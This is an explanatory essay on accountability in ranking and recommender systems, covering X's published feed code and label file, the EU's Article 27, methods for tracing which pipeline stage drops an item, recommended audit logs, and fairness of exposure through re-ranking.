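Mick also noticed that X had rewritten a spam rule so that people who answer replies to their own posts no longer risk a label. The same update appeared to stop giving posts that fish for replies any points for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this change was live because one switch is missing from the public code. A careful reader of the August release can therefore tell the general direction of X's changes to the feed but cannot predict where a given post will rank.

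Coleman's other offer bears on the fourth question. X's engineers will consider "pull requests", which are edits to the code that outsiders submit for approval. Coleman hoped the public would not only see the algorithm but help write it. No earlier release came closer to giving outsiders the power to reshape the feed. An edit can change a filter or a scoring weight, but it can't change what the model has learned, which X says mostly determines the ranking. The offer also doesn't oblige X to explain a refusal to the person who submitted the edit, so in Bovens's terms it is participation rather than accountability.

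### The label file

Only some users can get "Under the Hood". X began with a random selection of accounts that were at least a year old, and users must have posted at least ten times in the previous month. The result is a file in JSON, a format meant for programs, which a person can read with some effort. The file that Roboin Blog printed covers all of July. X generated it on August 8, and the programmer had access to it by the end of that month.

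X has since added to the file. In August, Musk promised to show users when governments ask for restrictions on posts, including the agency and its legal grounds (exchange4media, *Elon Musk says X to make govt content takedown requests more visible*, 2026). On September 21, X added reductions in reach that result from local law (Washenko, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*, 2026).

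For each label, the file gives a short reason, the effect and the number of posts, but does not identify the posts. The programmer knows that X's systems judged two posts to be spam, but not which two of the 383. The file has no field for a complaint, only links to the public code and to two pages of X's help center. One of those pages, *Our range of enforcement options*, says that authors can appeal when X limits a post for breaking its rules. This is an improvement on 2023, when Twitter's *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach* warned that feedback on a label guaranteed neither a response nor restored reach.

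The other page, X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited*, covers reductions that need not involve breaking a rule, including those caused by quality ranking, experiments, technical faults and spam detection systems. On that page, X invites users to report the issue but does not mention an appeal. The two posts in the July file carry a spam label, so they seem to belong there. But X's rules also forbid spam, so a user could reasonably try both routes. Either way, the user would first have to work out which posts to complain about.

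An empty file also doesn't prove that X hasn't demoted an account's replies. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026), Bax reports that when the spam system catches a reply from an account with a grey badge or a high reputation score, the code skips the label but still sets the reply's ranking score to zero. Bax had not seen an "Under the Hood" file and inferred that it would show labels but no scores. The one from Roboin Blog fits that inference, since it lists post labels and account labels but no scores. If other files look the same, a ministry with a grey badge whose reply X had buried would find no trace of it in the file. Only X can count how often this happens, and Bax notes that the code does keep a count.

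### When the whole formula is public

Even if X published everything, including the production model, people might still not understand its rankings. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, and Ellen Goodman, a law professor, explained why in *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers* (2016). They distinguish "syntactic transparency", which means publishing the code or formula, from making the outcome interpretable. They point out that a rank, unlike an absolute score, depends on everybody else's score.

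A hypothetical employer shortlists applicants by adding 80% of their interview mark to 20% of their written test mark, both out of 100. It publishes this whole formula, and four people apply.

| Applicant | Interview | Test | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 79 | 95 | 82.2 | 1 |
| Bell | 80 | 70 | 78.0 | 2 |
| Amara | 81 | 40 | 72.8 | 3 |
| Diaz | 82 | 30 | 71.6 | 4 |

Amara knows the formula and her own marks, so she can work out that she scored 72.8. She cannot tell whether that score puts her on a shortlist of two, because that depends on Chen's and Bell's marks, which she has never seen. If two stronger candidates apply tomorrow, she drops to fifth even though nothing about her has changed.

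The formula would also mislead her about the cause of the ranking. The interview counts four times as much as the test, but the interviewers gave everyone almost the same mark, so the test determined the final order, which is exactly the reverse of the interview order. An applicant who read the published weights and spent the week practicing for the interview would have prepared for the wrong thing. Stoyanovich and Goodman also warn that rankings can be unstable. Here, two more marks in the interview would have lifted Diaz above Amara.

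X's scoring weights are easy to misread in the same way. The weight for "not interested" is −55.72 and the weight for a like is 0.708, a ratio of almost 79 to 1 in size, but each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of that action, and the model may predict that a like is far more probable. If it gives a post a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of "not interested", the post gains 0.071 points and loses 0.056, so the two almost cancel out. If the chance of "not interested" is 0.2%, the post loses 0.111 points, which outweighs the like. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the prediction reverses the result, and nobody outside X can run the model that makes the prediction.

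The employer could easily help Amara by disclosing the spread of marks in each part and the score of the last person shortlisted. She would learn more from these than from the formula, and neither reveals anything about a named applicant. This is harder to do for a feed, because every reader's list has different competitors and the pool changes by the minute.

### What Article 27 asks for

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the rule that the Glasgow participants practiced on, requires platforms to explain a recommender's main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions, rather than release code. The explanation must cover at least the criteria that most affect what people see and the reasons for their relative importance. If users have several options for changing the parameters, the platform must make those options easy to reach from where the ranked items appear. A separate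 article requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling.

X has published far more than Article 27 requires in some respects, since the article does not require source code, model parameters or prompts. Bax, who was looking for a breach, concluded that withholding the prompts was not one. Bax adds that these provisions have no exemption for gaming, so X's stated reason for withholding the prompts, to prevent gaming, is not what makes the exclusion lawful. But the law also requires platforms to explain their ranking parameters and "the reasons for their relative importance", and X's code gives a scoring weight of −55.72 without a reason. A platform that took this requirement seriously would have to say why a reader's boredom should count for so much more than a like, which would be closer to the justification that Bovens's definition of accountability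 requires.

How seriously platforms must take Article 27 remains unsettled. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year, and the audit covers Article 27. But the article's terms "main" and "most significant" are loose, and the Glasgow researchers complained that auditors have discretion over such terms. The Commission's enforcement against X has concentrated on other duties. Its first decision, a €120 million fine in December 2025, concerned the blue checkmark, the advertisement archive and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it widened a separate investigation to cover how X manages the risks of its recommender system. Neither case depends on whether X describes its main parameters well enough.

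Of the three subjects of the fine, researchers' access to data matters most for testing, because checking a platform's description of its parameters against its behavior requires data on what the feed showed to whom. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter* reports that the laboratory, based at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, asked X for data under the Act in October 2025. X rejected the request in December, the same month as the fine, without further justification.

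Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study, released five days after the August release, which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest and fills people's screens accordingly. Outside research can find this kind of fault, but nobody could establish it by reading a list of main parameters or 370,523 lines of code, because it concerns the people reading the feed as well as the software.

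### Reasons without a button

Article 27 puts the reasons in the terms and conditions and the controls beside the feed, so a fully compliant platform may still keep the two apart. The apps do little to connect them, since almost none of the on-screen cues about ranking that Guo and Wei collected came with a way to contest a decision. They sorted the cues by what a user could do with them, so their categories work much like the four questions above, applied to buttons and notices instead of code.

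"Under the Hood" follows the same pattern. It gives a reason (possible spam) and an effect (no recommendations to non-followers), but users have to find the appeal page themselves. X could link all three without publishing anything more about its models. It already counts the labeled posts, so it must at some point have known which ones they were. The programmer at Roboin Blog suspects that X leaves the posts out to prevent abuse. A spammer might indeed learn something from the list, but an honest user would learn which two posts to appeal.

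## Finding the stage at which the problem arose

X's label file at least gives its users a reason. Most people whose item is missing from a list get none, and they can't tell why it is missing from the list itself. The seller of the rainproof hiking shoes, for example, sees ten listings for walking boots. The marketplace may have rejected the shoes, its retrieval software may have missed them, or its ranker may have placed them 11th or 900th.

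Even the operator's engineers, who can look up the ranker's score, often can't tell from it at which stage the problem arose. Only items that reached the ranker have a score, so the shoes have none. The final place of an item with a score depends partly on which other items reached the ranker, just as Amara's place depended on who else applied for the job. In a case described below, a film rises from 15th place to 6th while its score stays the same.

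### Where an item can drop out

Many pipelines run several retrieval methods side by side and merge their lists before ranking. The merged list often has room for only some of the items, so an item can also be dropped during merging.

| Where the item was lost | What would have happened to the shoes | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The marketplace rejected the listing or never indexed it | The rejection with its date and reason, or an index with no entry for the shoes |
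| Retrieval | No method picked them for this query | The full list that each method returned |
| Merging | One method found them, but they fell below the cut in the combined list | The lists before and after merging |
| Ranker | They reached the candidate pool and scored too low | The scores of all candidates, with the model version |
| Late-stage filter | A rule hid them, for example as a duplicate | The rule, the item and the time |

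Google's *URL Inspection tool* already gives website owners a record for the corpus. It shows whether a page is in the search index and, if not, usually why, for instance because the site's own settings forbid indexing. A page with the status "URL is not on Google" cannot appear in the results, so its owner knows the problem arose at the corpus. Google warns that an indexed page may still not appear, and the tool does not check for penalties imposed by Google's staff or for legal removals. The owner of an indexed page can therefore rule out one row of the table but has to guess about the rest.

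For retrieval, Elastic's *Explain a document match result* describes a command in the company's search software that shows why a particular document matches or fails to match a query. Running it requires permission to read the index, so a marketplace engineer could run it on the shoes, but the seller could not.

Most omissions may happen at retrieval, though the evidence is thin. *Re:CAP* (2026) analyzes 86 queries on which a tool for finding gaps in retrieval did worse than a plain search. Of the 20,146 relevant documents that the tool missed, 98.6% never appeared in any of its searches, and a later judging step rejected the other 1.4%. But one collection of biomedical papers accounted for 20,082 of those documents. A query there has about 493 relevant documents on average, and the tool could return only about 378, so it was bound to miss many. The other three collections had only 64 missing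 documents, about 95% of which never appeared in the tool's searches.

Losses in merging are rarer, and they are easy to overlook because the retrieval log records that the item was found. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, merged the results of BM25 and an embedding model on seven test collections with about 13,700 queries. The best merging method improved the average result on every collection. It also gave the embedding model 70% of the weight, so it tended to move down documents that only BM25 had found. When only BM25 had a relevant document in its top ten, merging made the list worse than BM25's own for 87% to 95% of queries. Usually the relevant documents moved down but stayed in the top ten, but for 77 queries merging pushed every relevant document out of it.

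*FUSE* (Vatsa, Belavadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Adobe that assigns failures to stages in an assistant that finds pictures for people's designs. The system compares each stage's output with what that stage should have produced. When a search for "stone pattern backgrounds" puts a weaker match first and the best match third, the system attributes the failure to the ranker. Some failures happen before retrieval begins, as when a user working on a coffee poster asked for a photo of beans and the assistant searched for black beans.

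The Adobe system's check on retrieval is crude, because a search fails only if it returns nothing. The best configuration passed 99.4% of the time, but a search that returned 200 pictures without the right one would also pass. When a search does return nothing, the check can't show which of the first two rows of the table applies. A request for a deer pattern found nothing, and Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that Adobe may have had no such picture or may have failed to index it.

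### Why switching off one component at a time fails

Engineers commonly look for a faulty component by ablation, which means switching off one component at a time and checking whether the result changes. This works when each component does a separate job, but retrieval methods overlap, so the remaining methods can hide the effect of switching one off.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use an election to illustrate the problem. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, since changing it would have changed the winner. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote would have changed the winner, so a test that changes one vote at a time finds that nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before this one became decisive.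 At 11–0, five others would have to switch to make the result 6–5, so each of the winner's supporters has a responsibility of 1/6, compared with 1 in the 6–5 election.

Li, Luo and colleagues applied this measure to ranking pipelines in *FunnelAudit* (September 2026). They built a pipeline with nine retrieval methods, which they call routes, including a list of popular items, methods that look for similar users or items, and several neural models. Each route returns up to 200 items. The pipeline merges the lists, and a neural ranker called SASRec orders the items using the user's history and displays the top ten.

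The audit starts with what Li and colleagues call an accountability contract, which follows Bovens's idea of an actor answering to a forum. The forum records the request, the disputed item, the length of the list and whether the item was on it. It then lists the controls under review, such as the switch for each route, and gives each one an owner and one permitted alternative setting, which for a route is "off". The contract also fixes the pipeline version, the stage where a rerun must begin and the rule for judging the outcome. Changing any of these changes the question, so two honest auditors with different contracts can reach different answers about the same list.

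Next, the auditor reruns the pipeline with every permitted combination of settings, without retraining the models. Nine switches give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Each rerun has to cover every later stage that the change affects. When a route is switched off, items from other routes fill the free places in the candidate pool, and the ranker orders a different set. If the auditor only deleted the route's items from the finished list, the result would be a list that the system could never have produced.

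The auditor then takes one control at a time and looks for the smallest set of other controls that meets two conditions. Switching that set alone must leave the outcome unchanged, and switching the audited control as well must reverse it. The number of controls in the set is k, and

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

A control scores 1 if it is decisive by itself (k = 0) and 0 if it is not decisive in any combination. For each control that scores above 0, the auditor keeps the records of the runs immediately before and after the final switch so that others can repeat them.

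### The case of *Mary Poppins*

For one user in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the pipeline left the 1964 film *Mary Poppins* out of the top ten, although seven of the nine routes had retrieved it. Li and colleagues audited SimpleX-I2I, which suggests films similar to those in the user's history and was one of the two routes that had not retrieved the film.

In this example the pipeline merged the lists by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each film a score of

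$$s = \sum_{r} \frac{w_r}{60 + \text{rank}_r}$$

where the sum runs over the routes that retrieved the film, rank is the film's place in that route's list, and w is the weight of the route. A film at the top of a route's list gets w/61 from it, and a film in 60th place gets w/120. The 200 films with the highest totals go on to the ranker.

| Routes switched off | *Mary Poppins* in the merged list | Place after ranking |
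|---|---|---|
| None | 87th | 15th |
| SimpleX-I2I | 81st | 15th |
| UserKNN, BPR and LightGCN-I2I | Below the top 200 | Never ranked |
| Those three and SimpleX-I2I | In the top 200 | 6th |

Switching off SimpleX-I2I alone moved the film up six places in the merged list but changed nothing for the user, so an engineer testing one route at a time would have ruled out SimpleX-I2I. UserKNN, BPR and LightGCN-I2I had all retrieved the film, so with those three off it lost much of its total score and fell out of the top 200. Switching off SimpleX-I2I as well brought the film back, because the route had been adding to the scores of competing films, and without it enough of them dropped below the cut. Three other routes had to be switched off before SimpleX-I2I affected the outcome, so k = 3 and its responsibility is 1/4.

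SASRec scores each film from the user's history, regardless of which others are in the pool, so the film's score was the same in 15th place as in sixth. Fourteen films ranked above it at first and five did at the end, so at least nine of the fourteen had left the pool.

The example also exposes a weakness in the rule. In the list the user got, *Mary Poppins* reached the ranker and lost there. With three routes off, it failed to reach the ranker, so SimpleX-I2I became decisive for a failure that had not happened. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar puzzle, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, but most people would say that only Suzy broke it. Their full definition has an extra condition that rules Billy out. Li and colleagues use a simpler rule without that condition, which would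 give Billy and Suzy 1/2 each. An auditor should therefore read both recorded runs and check whether the item was lost at the same stage as in the original list. If not, the score is weaker evidence about what happened to the user.

### What the audit found in 258,809 cases

Li and colleagues ran the audit on MovieLens, Amazon beauty products and the sales records of an online shop. Each of the 258,809 cases pairs a user with an item that the user later rated highly, reviewed or bought, so a good list might well have included it. They tried three merging methods: keeping everything, reciprocal rank fusion, and a quota for each route. The quota method has a tenth control, which bypasses the quotas. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of dataset and merging method.

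Between 4.24% and 16.24% of cases had at least one responsible control. Testing controls one at a time missed 92.55% to 99.64% of the pairs made up of a case and a control responsible for it. More thorough shortcuts also missed pairs. For items left off the list, testing each control together with up to two others found 4% to 23% of the responsible pairs, and trying 128 random combinations found 71% to 86%. An operator's report that a quick search found no cause is therefore very weak evidence that there was none.

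Average importance scores, a common way to divide credit among components, did not reliably identify the responsible controls. The best known, the Shapley value, averages a component's effect over all the orders in which the components could be switched. For omissions that had a responsible control, the control with the highest Shapley value was a responsible one in only 25% to 61% of cases.

The merging method affected which routes were found responsible more than it affected the lists themselves. Changing the method altered whether the item appeared in only 0.31% to 2.39% of cases. But among items that stayed off the list under both methods, 21% to 54% of the findings that a route was responsible held under only one method. An outsider whose copy of a pipeline reproduces almost every list correctly could still blame the wrong team.

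In 89.80% to 97.56% of omissions, no permitted combination of settings brought the item back. This follows largely from the kind of control in the contract, since switching off routes mostly removes items, and it does not show that the omissions had no cause in the pipeline. If the pipeline keeps everything that the routes return, an item that no route retrieved stays missing in all 512 runs. An item that reached the ranker can rise only if stronger competitors leave the pool while at least one of its own routes stays on. Quotas let the settings recover a few more items, because switching off one route gives the others larger quotas, and the bypass removes the limits altogether. That is probably why some setting could reverse 10.20% of the omissions on MovieLens with quotas and only 5.70% without them.

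The figures for items that made the list are equally lopsided in the opposite direction. Every one of these items had a responsible control, because switching off all nine routes empties the list, so some switch along the way must remove each item.

So a finding that no permitted change would have helped leaves most of the pipeline untested. Suppose an auditor used this method on the rainproof shoes. The marketplace's word matching had missed them, and switching it off would not bring them back, so every control would score 0. Yet the word matching was clearly the cause, since a retrieval method based on meaning might have found them. The audit could detect this only if the contract allowed changes that add something, such as a second retrieval method, a larger candidate pool or a different ranker. Li and colleagues say that a forum could include the ranker if it can specify a stable alternative,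 but they did not test this. Their audit could not have found SASRec responsible for *Mary Poppins*, although SASRec put the film in 15th place.

This gives whoever writes the contract a lot of power. An operator that chose its own list of permitted changes could get a correct certificate that nearly all its omissions were nobody's responsibility. The forum has to choose the list, and people with grievances should be able to propose additions.

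### How far the method reaches

The nine routes come from a published design, and the pipeline has two stages, with no re-ranker or late-stage filters. Li and colleagues had no real forum or owners, so they assigned those roles themselves. A separately written program reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes that they checked, which is good evidence that the audit was computed correctly but little evidence of how often a live platform would show the same pattern. The number of reruns is also a problem because it doubles with each extra on/off control, and twenty controls would need more than a million reruns for a single request.

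An outsider cannot do any of this unless the operator cooperates or is forced to. Replaying a request requires the user's history as it stood at the time, the output of every route and the exact version of every model, so even X's unusually large code release would not be enough.

Finding the cause also doesn't fix the problem. Switching off four of the nine routes to show one user *Mary Poppins* would probably lose other films that people wanted, because on MovieLens the nine routes together retrieved 78% of the films that users went on to like, while the best single route retrieved 56%. Knowing the cause helps narrow down where to look, but the right response might be to change the merging weights or to leave the system as it is.

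It also doesn't establish blame, which Chockler and Halpern treat separately because it depends on what the person knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others 0, while each has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that what someone should have known may matter more in law than what they did know. The engineer who added SimpleX-I2I could hardly have foreseen its effect on one user's chance of seeing *Mary Poppins*. A team that had seen the same route displace thousands of small sellers would have had reason to expect it to do so again.

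### Explanations built from the user's own past

Many researchers explain recommendations in a way that sounds similar. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest set of a user's own actions without which the top recommendation would have been different. In its example, Alice sees a backpack because she bought hiking shoes, reviewed a camera and rated a power bank. If she had done none of these, she would have seen an iPad Air instead. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) looks for the past choices without which the lower-ranked of two items would have outranked the higher one.

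These methods change the user's history and leave the pipeline alone, whereas Li and colleagues do the reverse. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) retested eleven methods of the first type, keeping the recommender's parameters fixed. Both kinds of answer can be correct for the same list. *Mary Poppins* might be missing from the user's list because of the films she has rated, and also because of how four routes interact when the pipeline merges their results.

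Which explanation helps depends on who is asking. Alice can act on the explanation of her backpack recommendation by deleting a purchase from her history, if the shop lets her. The seller of the shoes cannot edit shoppers' histories, and a regulator cannot tell from a list of Alice's purchases which team is responsible. In a dispute, such an explanation could shift attention onto the user's behavior when the fault lay in the pipeline, as algorithmic recourse could.

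Most of these methods also start from an item that is on the list. Varasteh and colleagues train theirs on pairs from the top ten, and Nguyen and colleagues measure whether a change pushes a recommended item out. Li and colleagues describe two earlier methods for explaining why an item is absent, which researchers call "why-not" explanation. One traces the absence to the data, the score or the model's parameters. The other looks for links between the user and other items that would bring the missing item in if added or removed. These methods come closest to what an excluded seller wants to know, but neither identifies who at the company controls the cause.

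Ghazimatin and colleagues argue that only a system's provider can give a true explanation of its results, and that outsiders can offer only plausible ones. The same applies to tracing an omission, except that a provider can let outsiders check its account by giving them the records.

### The records to demand

Even operators do not always have those records. Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2026), in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, studied Adobe Express, a design tool with both an ordinary search page and an AI assistant. They report that current production logs have no shared field connecting a search to what anyone later did with its results. If a user exports a design from the chat, the export is recorded in a different session and the user is logged as having given up.

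Liang and colleagues propose four additional fields: an identifier for each search, the full ranked list it returned, the item that the user or the assistant then used, and the identifier of the search that supplied that item. None of these needs a new model, but Adobe Express had not yet added any. Liang and colleagues consider the full list the most valuable, provided the software saves it before any later step filters or reorders it. With only the displayed list, an engineer cannot tell whether retrieval missed an item or the assistant discarded it.

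Liang and colleagues also found that the assistant ran a search for only 0.31% of prompts. Most of the others were requests for edits that needed no search, but they suspect that the assistant sometimes generates a design when the user wanted it to find one. Someone whose template was not shown would then find no search in the logs, so the log should also record the decision whether to search.

Every record needs a named owner who can explain it and has the authority to change the component behind it. One owner should also answer for the whole pipeline, because most of the controls found responsible were decisive only in combination with others. With quotas, for example, 11% to 14% of the findings that held a route responsible for an omission also depended on changing the quota rule, which a different team may run. An auditor should ask for the following, kept for at least as long as someone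 can dispute the result.

| Record for each request | Owner |
|---|---|
| An identifier that all later records repeat, and the user history that the system used | Head of data |
| The decision whether to search, and the query that the software sent | Team that interprets requests |
| Each route's full list, before merging | Team that runs the route |
| The merged list, with the rule, weights and cut-off | Team that runs merging |
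| The score of every candidate, and the model version | Ranking team |
| Each item that a filter hid or demoted, and the rule it applied | Policy team |
| The setting of every control, and the alternatives available at the time | Executive in charge of the whole pipeline |

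## Working out whether a late filter can repair the problem

The stage that lost an item is not always the one an operator should change. If retrieval lost it, changing retrieval can mean rebuilding an index or retraining a model, while adding a rule to the finished list requires neither. The Glasgow participant who compared filtering to tape thought such rules came too late. Whether they do depends mostly on what is in the candidate pool, which an operator with good logs can count.

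### How much the later stages can change

Stages after retrieval can only reorder or remove the items that retrieval passed on, so no re-ranker could recover the rainproof shoes. An operator could write a late rule that inserts items from outside that set, but the rule would then be another retrieval step.

For a group of items, such as the listings of small sellers, what a late stage can achieve depends on how many of them are in the pool and how much exposure the group ought to get. Researchers commonly estimate the exposure at position *p* as

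$$\text{exposure}(p) = \frac{1}{\log_2(p+1)}$$

First place gets an exposure weight of 1, second 0.63, fifth 0.39, tenth 0.29 and hundredth 0.15. A group's exposure is the sum of the weights for the places its items hold. The weights come from NDCG, the measure of list quality that the Glasgow researchers used, so they are a convention and not a measurement of any particular site's readers.

Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis (2024), in *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings*, use this model to argue that the number of a group's documents in a list usually matters more than their positions. In a ranking of 100 documents, five documents in the top five places get a total exposure of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39, or about 2.95. Twenty documents in places 81 to 100 get about 0.15 each, or 3.07 altogether. The larger group therefore gets more exposure even when it is ranked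 last and the smaller group first. (The paper prints the formula with the 1 outside the logarithm, which would give 0.30 at fifth place, but its worked example uses 0.39.)

Order still matters, since moving the five from the bottom of the list to the top raises their exposure from 0.75 to 2.95. The comparison assumes a reader who might look at all 100 places. If the page displays only ten, the twenty documents at the bottom get no exposure, and the ten visible places share a total of 4.54. A late stage that puts a group's candidates in the best places can then reach at most the following shares.

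| Group's candidates in the pool | Exposure in the top places | Largest possible share of a ten-place list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 36% |
| 3 | 2.13 | 47% |
| 5 | 2.95 | 65% |
| 10 or more | 4.54 | 100% |

Suppose a marketplace wants small sellers to get 30% of the exposure. A re-ranker can't reach that target if the pool has only one small seller. With two, it can if it puts one first and the other no lower than fifth. If five small sellers make the page, they get at least 35% in any order. The pool therefore limits the re-ranker only when it holds too few small sellers, which for a modest target can mean just one. If a pool of 1,000 listings includes 40 from small sellers, the re-ranker can give them any share of the exposure.

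The count should include only candidates that a shopper would be glad to see. A re-ranker could meet the target by putting two irrelevant listings at the top, but that would waste the two most valuable places on the page.

### Predicting a shortage before retrieval runs

Since the pool limits what a late filter can do, Jaenich and colleagues try to predict, before the software retrieves anything, how a query will divide exposure among groups. An operator could then give a group more weight in retrieval for the queries where that is needed.

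For each word of the query, their predictor averages the scores of the 100 documents in the group that match that word most strongly. If fewer than 100 match, it counts the missing ones as zero, because a group with one excellent match and nothing else can fill only one place. It then combines the averages for all the words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection, and scales the results so that the groups can be compared.

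Jaenich and colleagues tested it with 96 queries on Wikipedia articles from the TREC Fair Ranking Track, a shared benchmark for this kind of research. They grouped the articles in several ways, including by region of the world and by popularity, and measured the distance between the groups' predicted and actual shares of the top 100, where 0 is a perfect prediction. For regions, with BM25 retrieval, the distance was 0.24, about 40% less than the next best method's 0.41. For popularity, the improvement was only about 3%.

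The rival methods were weak competition because they were adapted from other tasks, mostly predicting how hard a query is. Jaenich and colleagues suggest 0.2 as an example of the accuracy to require before using a predictor, and 0.24 does not meet it. They have not yet tested whether adjusting retrieval based on a prediction improves the final list, which is the step that would help people.

### How a fair last step can produce an unfair total

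A pool can hold enough candidates for every request and still lead to unequal exposure over many requests. Bower, Lum and colleagues, then at Twitter, noticed that shuffling candidates at random sometimes made exposure less equal, although researchers often treat a random order as the most equal arrangement possible. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) explains why, using an example with ten users and ten producers, A to J.

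Retrieval gives each of ten users a pool of four candidates, and each user looks only at the one ranked first. The ranker puts a different producer first for each user, so every producer gets one view. But producer J is in all ten pools, usually in last place. If the operator shuffles each pool, J has a one-in-four chance of coming first for each user and would get 2.5 views on average.

| Producer | Pools that include it | Views, ranked by relevance | Expected views, shuffled | Expected views, weighted by rarity |
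|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.01 |
| A, B, C | 4 each | 1 | 1 | 1.10 to 1.12 |
| D to I | 3 each | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 to 0.99 |

Shuffling treats the four candidates in each list identically, but J still comes out far ahead because retrieval put it in more pools. This can easily happen on a real platform. When retrieval finds too few candidates for someone, operators may fill the gap with popular items, which then appear in many pools without being especially relevant to anyone.

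Bower and colleagues repair this at the last stage. Their method fills the list one place at a time, and each remaining candidate's chance of getting the place is proportional to

$$\alpha e^{\beta r} + \frac{1}{W + \alpha}$$

where *r* is the candidate's relevance score, *W* is the number of pools it appears in, and the operator chooses α and β. When α is large, relevance decides the order. As α approaches zero, rarity decides it. The last column of the table applies the second extreme to the ten users, and J drops back to about one view. The method works by treating J worse than its rivals in every individual list. It also has a price. At this extreme, only about 28% of the users would see first the item that the ranker judged best for them, compared with all of them before. Larger values of α give up some equality to recover relevance.

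In a simulation with 2,000 users and 1,000 items, Bower and colleagues made ten items of low relevance much more likely to enter the pools. Shuffling gave the top 1% of items more than 20% of all views. The usual way of adding randomness cut that share to 6% at best, and the new method cut it to 2%. On data about loan applicants, no other method reduced the share below 12%, while the new method reduced it below 3% with lists of the same quality. Bower and colleagues built the imbalance into both tests, so the results don't measure how common it is.

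Bower and colleagues had practical reasons for acting late. A platform's pools come from many sources that run independently, such as popular accounts and the accounts a user's contacts follow, and coordinating these sources could slow every request or leave some users with too few candidates. But the method has to estimate how often each item enters the pools, and that changes constantly. Some pools also can't be repaired by any ordering. If a page shows three recommendations and a pool contains only four producers, none of them in any other pool, one of the four gets no views. Bower and colleagues accept that when pools are very unequal, an operator may have to change the pools themselves.

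### Better rankers and better pools

An operator might hope that a more capable re-ranker would spread exposure more fairly on its own. Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026), in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, tested six re-rankers, including MonoT5, the one in the Glasgow workshops. Three write out their reasoning before judging a document. Each of the six reordered the top 500 Wikipedia articles for queries from the 2022 edition of the TREC benchmark.

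The fairness score compares each group's exposure in the top ten with a target and reaches 1 if they match. It stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 throughout, while relevance, measured by NDCG, varied from 0.247 to 1.000. The lowest relevance score was for BM25's list before any re-ranking, and the worst re-ranked list scored 0.271. The highest was for a pool that Samuel and colleagues assembled using the benchmark's answer key, so it was full of relevant articles.

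The developers of these re-rankers trained them on relevance alone, and the prompts did not mention fairness. The text of an article also often fails to reveal the attribute being scored. When Samuel and colleagues scored each attribute separately on the answer-key pool, the best result for the location of an article's subject was 0.83, compared with 0.97 for the first letter of the article's title. Another possible reason the combined score hardly changed is that it covers eight attributes at once, and ten places may be too few to match a target with so many categories.

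The experiment shows that improving relevance leaves exposure roughly where retrieval put it, but not that a re-ranker is unable to change exposure. One example from Samuel and colleagues suggests that it can. For a query about types of sailboats, seven of BM25's top ten articles had American subjects. After re-ranking, the top ten included boats from Indonesia, Palau and Portugal, which must already have been in the pool. They recommend more diverse collections and better retrieval, and leave the easier experiment of steering a re-ranker toward fairness for later.

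*The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) provides better evidence for intervening before the filtering stage. The researchers changed the ratings from which a recommender learns. In MovieLens, about 20% of films have around 65% of the ratings, and popular films also tend to get higher ratings. A model trained on such data learns mainly what popular films are like and recommends them too often.

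Mansoury and colleagues replaced each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item. If one film has seven ratings of 5 and three of 4, and another has seven ratings of 3 and three of 4, their formula converts a 4 to 27 for the first film and 91 for the second. General enthusiasm for a film therefore no longer raises all of its scores.

One study trained one recommender on the original ratings and another on the corrected ones, took pools of 20, 50 or 100 candidates from each, and used re-rankers to choose ten items from each pool. On MovieLens, one re-ranker with 20 candidates from the corrected model put 33.5% of the catalogue into at least one user's list, with an NDCG of 0.11. With 100 candidates from the original model, the same re-ranker reached 25.3% and 0.068. A second re-ranker showed a similar pattern on four datasets and ran 72% to 78% faster with the shorter pools.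 The one exception was a 12% fall in equality of exposure on a set of Google business reviews.

A small pool of candidates can beat a large one if it is already varied, because the re-ranker can then choose a varied list from highly ranked films. If the first 20 candidates are nearly all popular films, the re-ranker can add variety only by choosing films that the model predicts the user will like less. Even the corrected lists were far from equal. On a scale where 1 means that every film appears equally often, the first re-ranker scored 0.05 with corrected ratings and 0.006 without. The correction also needs plenty of data, because percentiles mean little for an item with only two ratings.

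### The case for correcting the re-ranker

Retrieval-augmented generation produces an answer instead of a list. The software retrieves documents, a re-ranker picks a few, and a language model writes an answer from them. Park, Rong and colleagues argue in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (October 2026) that the re-ranker is the right part of this pipeline to correct.

One of their reasons is that, by the rule about later stages, a retriever that has to pursue fairness as well as relevance may lose documents for good, whereas a re-ranker cannot remove any that retrieval found. The other is that the retriever turns each document into numbers before any query exists, so it can hardly take account of which person a document supports in answer to a particular question. The re-ranker reads the question and the document together.

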